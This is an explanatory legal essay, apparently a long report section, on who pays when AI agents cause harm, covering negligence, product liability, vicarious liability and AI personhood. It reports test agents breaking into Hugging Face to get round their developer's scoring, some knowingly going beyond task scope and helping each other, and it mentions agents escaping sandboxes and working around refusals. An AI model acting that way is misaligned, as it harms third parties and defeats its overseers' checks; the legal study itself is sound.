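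| Joint liability, with the missing share spread in proportion | $714,000 | $286,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but the wholesaler has promised to cover the developer's losses | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but a contract limits what the developer owes the wholesaler to $50,000, and the clinic sues the wholesaler | $950,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

The $50,000 cap helps the developer only if the clinic sues the wholesaler. If the clinic sues the developer instead, the cap is irrelevant because the developer is the one claiming a contribution, and the split returns to $714,000 and $286,000. A developer with good lawyers will therefore ask the wholesaler for both a cap and a promise to cover its losses. That promise helps only if the wholesaler can pay. If the wholesaler also went bankrupt, the developer would owe the clinic the whole $1,000,000.

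A&O Shearman describes companies between the model developer and the final customer as the "squeezed middle" because they may have to accept liability to their customers without being able to pass it back to the developer. Hospitals can be in a similar position. The taskforce thinks an NHS trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step, and would then have to claim a contribution from the developer.

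Tomašev and colleagues suggest covering the missing share by making agents deposit a bond before they take on high-stakes work. If an independent overseer found that an agent had acted negligently, the money would go to an insurance pool or to the victim. A $300,000 bond from the tracking company would have paid the clinic in full even under separate liability. But the amount would have to be set before anyone knew the size of the loss, and a large bond would keep small companies out.

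The clinic's own contracts can matter as much as those between the defendants. Suppose the clinic had been the wholesaler's customer and had agreed to limit any claim against the wholesaler to $100,000. Under separate liability, the clinic would recover $100,000 from the wholesaler and $200,000 from the developer. Under English joint liability, it could claim the full loss from the developer, who could recover no more than $100,000 from the wholesaler. The developer, with 20 per cent of the fault, would bear $900,000 because of a contract it had never seen.

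## Does an AI agent count as a defective product?

To win in negligence, the clinic in the vaccine example has to find a careless decision somewhere in the chain. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective goods, lets it blame the agent's design instead. A person whose kettle explodes has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not what anyone at the factory knew or intended. Product liability therefore seems well suited to harm that nobody planned. It works better in Europe than in the United States, though even the new European rules would have helped almost none of the people and companies that agents have harmed so far.

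### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a soda bottle that explodes on its way into the fridge. If that one bottle left the factory with a crack, it has a manufacturing defect. If the company made every bottle too thin, the design is defective. If the bottles are sound but burst when they get warm, and the label does not say so, the defect is a failure to warn.

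A company can be liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. For design and warning defects, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" liability has moved closer to negligence, because the claimant must show that the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative design or gave an inadequate warning.

A misbehaving agent rarely resembles a product with a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because every customer gets the same model. A claimant could argue that an agent departs from its intended design when it does what its developer tried to train out of it. That argument would be very useful to victims, who would not need to propose a better design. It is a stretch, though, because the developer chose the training that produced the bad behaviour.

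Warning claims are not much more promising. In the vaccine example, the developer had published a warning, so a customer who ignored it could hardly claim there was none. The clinic was a bystander and never had a chance to act on any warning. Bystanders can sometimes sue over a defective product. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, has extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders. But the clinic's best argument would be that the design was defective.

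### What would a safer agent look like?

Courts use two main tests to judge a product's design. Under one, the product must be as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Few customers yet have settled expectations about what an agent may do while pursuing a goal, so the test gives a jury little guidance.

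The other way to judge a design is to weigh its risks against its benefits. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects this with the Learned Hand test from negligence law, which considers the burden of taking precautions. For an agent, that is the burden of adding content filters, requiring human approval or banning the creation of certain sub-agents. Safeguards that users can easily get around count against the developer if it could feasibly have built stronger ones.

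Suppose the developer could have made its agent ask a person before changing anything on another company's system. The interruptions would cost the average customer $50 a year, but they would cut the yearly chance that a customer's agent causes a $1,000,000 loss from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000. The expected loss per customer would fall from $200 to $40. That saving of $160 is more than the $50 cost, so the agent is defective without the step. If the interruptions cost $200, perhaps because people buy agents to avoid being asked, the same agent is not defective under this test.

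The calculation is nearly the same as in negligence, but it covers all the developer's customers instead of one wholesaler. Customers who use the agent to tidy their own files would be interrupted for almost no benefit. A developer would therefore argue that the safer setting should be optional, and the dispute might come down to whether it should be the default.

A commentary in the National Law Review casts doubt on whether this analysis suits language models at all, because nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming. That is a serious problem for a claimant who proposes a better-trained model as the alternative design, since the claimant would have to show that such a model was possible and would have behaved differently. It is much less serious if the alternative is a change to the software around the model.

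Most of the safeguards Yao wants developers to build in are alternatives of that kind. For an agent that wrote and published an attack on someone's reputation, Yao prescribes both a confirmation step and checks that the agent is still pursuing its user's goal.

OpenAI's own experiments suggest that it already had a safer alternative to its test set-up, the one it uses in commercial products. OpenAI would reply that the test was meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards, which the safer set-up could not have shown.

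### Chatbots in American courts

A court first has to accept that software is a product. The legal text that Florida and many other states adopted gives examples of products such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judges have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they rejected claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the rulebooks of Dungeons and Dragons. They have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

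The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had become attached to Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the Character.AI app was a service and that its output was speech, which the First Amendment protects.

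In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The mother's complaint about sexual conversations concerned content, but she also complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

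The ruling on Google may matter more for agent chains. The mother alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google contributed technology and computing power the app needed to run. The judge held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Google would not have been liable merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published. By the same reasoning, a developer that supplies its model to a company selling agents could be liable for the finished agent, but a laboratory that only publishes research would not be.

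The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the allegations were true. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle this and other families' cases, with no admission of liability in the filings. Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. An article on defending such claims, republished by Mondaq, treats whether the chatbot was a product as still open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, reads the order as rejecting the argument that software can never be a product. The order's wording supports the guide's reading, but only for complaints about design.

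In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT. The plaintiffs blame its "sycophantic design" and hurried safety testing, according to the National Law Review. In May, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's claim over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

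The product liability cases have mostly involved chatbot conversations that harmed the user. The line between design and expression should cause less trouble with agents, because an agent that sends a cancellation command to a gym's booking system is not expressing an idea. The type of loss will cause more trouble. Product liability has always covered claims by families over a death, but agents have mainly caused companies to lose money and data. American courts generally reject claims for purely financial loss in both product liability and negligence cases.

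### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create federal product liability rules for AI systems. According to the senators' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that takes or facilitates "actions", so it would cover agents.

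The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous products, according to a summary on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The wholesaler in the vaccine example did neither, unless giving its agents broad permissions counts as a modification, so most of the legal pressure would fall on the developer. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says people could also sue over harm that happened before the bill became law, which raises questions of fairness but could let the bill cover the incidents of 2026.

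PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee. After the summer's intrusions, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. That settles, for the EU, the question that troubled the Florida judge. The directive applies to products that companies first supply or put into use after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update or its continued learning changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

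The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if its author supplies it outside any commercial activity. The exemption might protect the author of a free agent tool, but a company that built the tool into a paid product would be liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how other products are likely to affect it, and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. The preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

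Under this approach, the maker of Matthias's self-taught lift would have to compensate a passenger the lift injured, but not the executive for the missed meeting. According to the preamble, a warning also cannot make a defective product safe. The developer's report about agents that work around refusals would therefore protect the developer much less than in a negligence claim.

Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court can make the company compile new documents and present them in a form that people can understand, which could be valuable when the raw evidence is an enormous log. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

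- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A legal duty to keep logs can be such a rule.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they would spare an injured person much of the difficulty, described in the section on negligence, of proving how a better agent would have behaved.

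### Defences and later changes

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect comes from obeying the law. It can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause is software, an update or a missing security update within its control. Most agents run on their developer's servers or receive regular updates, so this argument will seldom work for their developers.

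A manufacturer can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. A developer might have used this defence for an agent that broke into a website in the spring of 2026. Since the July disclosures, it would be hard to argue that nobody could discover such behaviour. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

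A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer itself. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a danger.

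A wholesaler that retrained a model to be more persistent might meet both conditions, but one that only wrote instructions and set permissions probably would not, because developers expect customers to do that. The wholesaler in the vaccine example would then owe nothing under the directive, even though its broad permissions caused much of the damage. An injured person would have to sue it for negligence.

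### National laws, and the United Kingdom

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into their own law. Austria looks likely to miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on a blog for small businesses, reports that consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November but that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so an Austrian victim would presumably have to rely on the old statute until the new one passes.

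The United Kingdom left the EU before the reform, so its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and it is doubtful whether an agent supplied over the internet qualifies. The Act also excludes damage to property that is not ordinarily for private use, so the clinic could not claim for its vaccines even if a court accepted the agent as a product.

### Which victims the directive leaves out

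The directive compensates only individual people, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. The French AI news site ActuIA reports in *Agents IA* (2026) that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who hand their login details to an agent will bear any losses themselves. The directive would not let those customers recover the money from the agent's manufacturer.

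The table applies these rules to cases from earlier sections, as if each had happened in the EU with a product the directive covers.

| Case | Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness class | A stranger lost a place on a waiting list | No, because this is not a listed kind of damage |
| Hugging Face | A company lost credentials and code and had to rebuild machines | No, because the victim is a company |
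| Medicare portal | An agent read non-public files | No, because the agent did not destroy or corrupt data, and a breach of privacy alone does not count |
| Davos sponsorship | The user paid nearly 4,000 euros | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Anthropic's test intrusion | A model deleted a company's records | Only if an individual lost private data |
| Vaccine example, the clinic | Vaccines worth $1,000,000 spoiled | No, because the clinic used them only for work |
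| Vaccine example, a patient | The patient falls ill after receiving a spoiled dose | Yes |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped some of the others. It would have made claims based on fault, which companies can bring as well as individuals, easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thought the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

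### Agents that nobody sold

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said in the same debate that she wants a new liability act to cover AI testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also describes harm during testing as a growing part of the European argument. Product liability developed around goods that companies sell, but most of the known intrusions happened in tests.

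The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives a leading US definition of a product, which covers property "distributed commercially for use or consumption". That definition would probably exclude the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Even a model already on sale is arguably a different product when its developer runs it with the safeguards switched off.

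The directive goes somewhat further, because a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. It can be liable once it puts the product "into service", which means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A European company that built its own agent to run its warehouse would qualify. Whether a safety test counts is less clear, and a test on American servers would probably not be a use in the EU. The manufacturer has to prove that it never put the product into service, so a laboratory would need records showing where and why it ran the agent.

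### Which product was defective?

Suppose the patient who received the spoiled vaccine sues. If a software company built the developer's model into the agent it sold to the wholesaler, the model is a component, and the patient can claim against both the software company and the developer. But the tracking company's agent is not a component merely because the other agents can exchange messages with it. The manufacturer must at least have agreed to the connection, and making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. The patient would therefore have to show that the tracking agent was itself defective, or at least likely to be.

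The easiest defect to prove may be in ordinary software rather than in an AI system. The directive treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. The haulage company's booking page let an outsider change a delivery, and the gym's booking software had a similar flaw. The maker of such a product owes the victim just as much when somebody else exploited the weakness. Victims may therefore find it simpler to sue over the weakness than over the agent that exploited it, but those lawsuits would do little to make agents safer.

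The question is harder still when every product works as its manufacturer intended. For example, two household agents from different companies, one managing the heating and the other buying cheap electricity, might keep reversing each other's settings until a pipe freezes and floods the house. The owner could argue that both manufacturers should have expected their agents to interact in the same home. If neither could have expected it, there may be no defective product. Member states may set up funds for victims who cannot get compensation, but the directive provides for them only where a defective product caused the damage.

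## Should the law treat an agent like an employee, or like a person?

If a clerk at the medical wholesaler, rather than an AI agent, had altered the haulage company's booking and spoiled the clinic's vaccines, the clinic could sue the wholesaler without having to find a defective product or a careless manager. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose, trained and supervised them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Companies now give agents work that clerks used to do, and several scholars think the rule should cover agents too.

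### Why employers pay

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) sets out two conditions for holding one party liable for harm that another causes. The two must have the right kind of relationship, and the harm must be closely enough connected with it. American law asks whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment, which means doing assigned work or something else under the employer's control. The employer is not liable if the employee was pursuing an independent course that was not meant to serve the employer. An English judge in 1834 described such a servant as being "on a frolic of his own". An employer is liable if its delivery driver hits a cyclist on his round, but probably not if the driver has borrowed the van for a weekend at the coast.

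Employees seldom have enough money to compensate the people they injure, while employers can buy insurance. Employers can also prevent harm by hiring, training and supervising people carefully. Lior adds that if a company had to pay for every wrong its agents commit, it would have a reason to consider using fewer of them. Under negligence law, a company that takes enough care is not liable, so it has no such reason.

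Vicarious liability still depends on whether the employee was at fault, not on how careful the employer was. If the clerk altered the booking because the haulage company had mistakenly told him to, and he had no reason to doubt it, neither he nor the wholesaler would owe the clinic anything. Software cannot legally be at fault.

### Who employs the agent?

Lior compares an AI with an employee who has no money. The law already deals with penniless employees by making the employer pay, and it can do the same here without giving the AI any rights or duties. Mukherjee and Chang object in *Operational Agency* that legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent, and an AI is not a person and cannot consent. Lior accepts that the comparison is imperfect but defends it because it makes a human being or a company pay.

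The harder problem is finding the employer, whom Lior calls the principal. A court could ask who gave the AI its task, as Israeli agency law suggests, or who was best able to guide and supervise it, which is closer to the American approach. Lior prefers the American approach because an AI serves continuously instead of running one errand. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over a small child while patrolling a shopping centre's car park. The shopping centre is the principal if it set the route and could watch the robot from a distance. If the designer knew of the fault and had not updated the software, both are principals, and the family can recover the whole loss from either.

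In the vaccine example, the wholesaler set the tasks and permissions, while the developer trained the model and could update it. Lior would let courts decide case by case which of them was the principal, and opposes naming one in advance. That weakens the main argument for the rule, which is that companies insure and supervise because they expect to pay. A company that learns only after the accident that it was the employer had no reason to do either.

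### Control and benefit

Because a company cannot act by itself, the law treats its employees' conduct as its own. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Mihailis Diamantis (2021), a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that the law singles out employees because companies control them and benefit from their work. Companies also control and benefit from many algorithms, so he would treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's when both conditions are met.

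Neither control nor benefit is enough alone to make a company responsible. A social media company controls its platform completely, but it would be odd to say that the company committed a crime because a user did, if the company earned nothing from it. Benefit alone gives equally strange results. Diamantis cites an estimate that internet search is worth $17,500 to the average user, while estimates of what Google earns from each user run from about $10 to $359. Users therefore get nearly all the benefit, but a firm whose staff use Google should not be held responsible for what Google does.

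Diamantis defines control as the power to design, monitor, modify, override or switch off the system. Uber had all these powers over the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, so under his approach the law would treat Uber as having struck her. He is less sure about Wanda Holbrook, who died in 2015 when a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area it was not supposed to enter. Her employer benefited from the robot but may not have been able to reprogram or stop it. If it could not, her husband would do better to sue whichever company could.

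This kind of control does not shrink as an agent becomes more autonomous, unlike the close direction the Ninth Circuit seemed to have in mind in the Amazon case. OpenAI did not know what 700 of its agents were doing in July, but it had trained them, ran them on its own systems and could have turned them off. It also wanted the test results for its business. Diamantis's test would therefore treat OpenAI as having broken into Hugging Face.

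Diamantis counts it as an advantage that judges created employer liability and could extend it without waiting for a legislature. He admits that litigants would spend a lot of time and money arguing over how much control and benefit is "substantial", especially when several companies have some of each.

### When the agent breaks the rules

A company whose agent has broken out of its sandbox will want to argue that the agent was on a frolic, meaning that it was acting outside its job. With human employees, that defence is weaker than it sounds. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus and caused an accident, although his employer had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable, because he was trying to win passengers for it. In most known agent cases, the agents likewise broke rules while pursuing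 a goal that somebody had set them.

Lior goes further and argues that an AI cannot leave its job, since it has no private life or interests. Lior sees the danger as "excessive loyalty", as when a humanoid robot, asked to touch its left ear with its right hand, tries to reach the ear through its head.

The Hugging Face intrusion makes this harder to accept. The agents were trying to get round OpenAI's scoring, which defeated the purpose of the test, and some put their own tasks at risk to help the group. A human employee who spoiled the company's test to help colleagues might well be on a "frolic", acting outside the scope of employment.

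Employers escape liability for what employees do in their own time because employees are entitled to a life that their employer does not control. Nobody has a similar reason to leave an agent unsupervised, and this is a stronger ground for denying companies the defence. The exception would also be awkward to apply to agents, because it depends on what the employee meant to do, and intent requires a mind.

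### What did the program know?

Diamantis's test of control and benefit determines only who acted, and he intends that victims should still have to prove fault. Critics of the present rule complain that a company can be liable for a rogue employee who deliberately evaded a sensible compliance programme, and that companies therefore spend too much on precautions. Under Diamantis's 2021 proposal, a company whose agent did harm could still defend itself by showing that it was not to blame.

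Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, would go further and make the company liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee", in criminal as well as civil cases. But the law treats an employee's intentions as the company's, and an algorithm has no intentions. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, concedes that most available models of vicarious liability fail his criteria for them, though he expects someone to find a better one.

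In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a court had to decide what a program's owner knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's programmer had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when it lacked market data. The exchange's software then bought ether from B2C2 for two customers at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

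Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A contract can fail on that ground if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew it, but here two programs had made the contracts. The Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade under such a mistake, so the contracts stood. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

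The majority's approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, but nobody chose how the wholesaler's agent found the parcel. Courts could still judge knowledge over the same period the judges used. What OpenAI's staff learned between May and July, after partly training the agents but before the intrusion, would then count against the company, though it would not prove that anyone knew about Hugging Face. Mance's question would help victims much more, because anyone who had read the agents' messages in July would have known that something was wrong.

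In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The decision did not depend on anyone's state of mind. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" say, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024), since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

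The tribunal therefore treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own, not as those of an employee or a person, and found that the company had been careless about their accuracy. Business Law Today puts the award at about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and notes that the tribunal is not a court. The reasoning works well when a company presents an AI to its customers as its own voice. It is less useful to a stranger such as the clinic, which received no statement from the wholesaler's agent.

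### Judging the agent by what it does

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts stop looking for the agent's intentions. The law often judges people by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presumes that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ayres and Balkin would apply standards like these to AI and hold the people and companies behind it responsible for the result.

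Ayres and Balkin use libel to show why intention matters less for software. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin point out that a language model has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They conclude that a false statement from a model is more like a defective product than a malicious article, and that courts should ask whether the companies that built the model took reasonable steps, such as adding filters.

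A court would have to decide whose behaviour to measure. If it measures the agent's, the clinic wins easily, because no reasonable clerk would go into another company's bookings and change one to find a parcel. If it measures the wholesaler's precautions, the clinic has only an ordinary negligence claim. Ayres and Balkin write about holding agents to objective standards, but they say this means holding people and organisations to standards of care and risk reduction. That sounds closer to measuring the wholesaler's precautions, which would change little in the vaccine case.

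Their reasoning also works better for compensation than for punishment. Although software has no liberty for a mens rea rule to protect, the managers who might go to prison do. A court cannot read an objective standard into a statute that uses the word "intentionally", as the main American hacking law does.

Mukherjee and Chang want to keep the traditional categories of fault and find new evidence for them. Under their proposed "permeable" legal fiction, a court would examine an AI system's behavior as though the system were an agent with aims, but only to see through it to the people who built and used it. They propose three features as evidence, which the last column of this table applies to Hugging Face.

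| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | Evidence from the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: what its makers trained or instructed it to achieve | Intent | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside the tools they were supposed to use. |
| Predictive processing: the risks it could identify before acting | Foresight | Some agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and joined in anyway. |
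| Safety architecture: the limits its makers built in | Care | OpenAI had switched off safeguards and, as far as METR understands, never built the check that the agents feared. |

The first feature lets a court distinguish grades of fault. If a company rewards a system for getting round copyright protection, that is direct evidence of intent to infringe. If the company tells the system to maximise the time users spend on an app "at all costs", the resulting harm suggests recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang also propose mapping the whole chain as a graph of people, companies and AI systems. In a hypothetical case they want this for, a user asks for a report on market trends and the agent sends out sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and under present rules both the user and the developer have good defences.

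The second feature is the most doubtful. Mukherjee and Chang compare a developer that ignores its system's warnings with tugboat owners whom an American court blamed in 1932 for having no radios to receive storm forecasts. They think the developer's position is worse because it already has the warnings. That is fair if the system raised an alert that somebody could have read in time. But the agents' remarks about the scope of their tasks were in thousands of transcripts that nobody was reading. The remarks help to prove negligence because they show what OpenAI could have found out, but they don't show what anyone there knew. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing about risks that appear in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed a description of nearly every known risk, so this rule could make almost any harm foreseeable.

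### Electronic persons

All of these proposals ultimately hold a human or a company responsible. The alternative is to give the agent its own legal status, so that the victim can sue it. In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with obligations including paying for the damage they cause. In 2017 the Parliament recommended exploring the idea, but the European Commission did not adopt it. An EU advisory committee called such a status "not appropriate" and warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost.

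Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI point out that companies are legal fictions too. In one version that Mukherjee and Chang describe, an advanced AI would resemble a limited company. It would have to carry insurance for its victims, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Where a solvent company already controls the agent, victims seem to gain little from this. The insurance would help them, but a legislature can require a company to insure its agents without making the agents legal persons.

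### Agents that nobody owns

The case for legal status is stronger when there is nobody else to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. They do not ask whether the agent is conscious or rational.

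Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind a string of shell companies. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. To make this possible, agents would have to register before doing business, and might have to deposit capital or carry insurance. A court could then cancel a harmful agent's registration.

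They reject the simpler rule that every agent must have a human or corporate owner, for two reasons. Owners can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did, and some agents will have no owner anyone can find. Vicarious liability would answer the first objection, since an employer's lack of foresight is no defence. It would not help with agents whose owners have died, disappeared or hidden themselves.

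The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks for those agents. A ship is valuable and there is only one of it, but an agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer, and the agent can copy itself and carry on under another name. Leibo and colleagues liken this to "phoenix companies", new companies set up to escape the debts of old ones. They want identities that agents cannot transfer, and records of which agent created which. These measures would work only if other businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents.

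Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument from game theory that agents with property could be deterred because they would have something to lose. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, replies that only human beings respond to the incentives that law creates. The July intrusion suggests that agents may respond to incentives, but badly. OpenAI's agents expected a check, which led them to attack another company instead of deterring them from cheating.

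Rajagopalan also objects, in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. This was true even of very old examples, which include Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. Leibo and colleagues use New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017, to show that personhood is flexible. But the river has human guardians, which an ownerless agent lacks.

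### Empty pockets and corporate shields

Someone who wins a judgment against an agent can collect only what the agent has. If the wholesaler's agent were a legal person with a deposit of $100,000, and the law treated the wholesaler only as its shareholder, the clinic would recover $100,000 of its $1,000,000 loss. If the law treated the agent as an employee, the wholesaler would owe the full amount.

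Leibo and colleagues borrow the idea of a deposit partly from Roman law, which let a master give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*. The master's liability for the slave's dealings could be limited to the value of that fund. Leibo and colleagues would still have the law pursue an operator who can be found. But if legislators copied the Roman limit on liability as well as the fund, companies would have good reason to set up agents with as little money as the rules allowed.

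Businesses have used separate companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that the divided fleet and minimal insurance were not enough to make the owner personally liable. If the law treated agents as persons, a company could do the same thing more easily, since creating a corporation takes some paperwork and starting a new agent takes seconds.

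An agent with no owner would still need a computer to run on, and probably a model from one of a few large developers. Leibo and colleagues propose that those developers refuse service to agents that lose their registration, though developers could not cut off an agent that runs on a model anyone can download. A court might also order a hosting company to switch the agent off. Either step could prevent further harm, but the clinic would be compensated only if somebody had set money aside beforehand.

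## Should companies pay even when they took every reasonable precaution?

If the wholesaler and the developer in the vaccine example both took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the clinic to bear its own loss. For a few dangerous activities, American law makes whoever carries them out pay anyway. Under Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, a person who uses explosives is liable for the resulting injury or damage "regardless of the amount of care used". This rule is called strict liability for abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous", activities. Several lawyers want to extend it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

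*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law will do more for AI safety than new rules. Existing law mostly requires fault or a defect, so a careful company often owes nothing under it.

### Blasting, burning straw and tigers

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its newest test for when an activity carries liability without fault, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, has two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. In one of the school's examples, a farmer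 burns off straw, and such fires reach neighbouring land about one time in ten even with every proper precaution. Driving kills far more people, but almost everyone drives, so an injured pedestrian usually has to prove fault.

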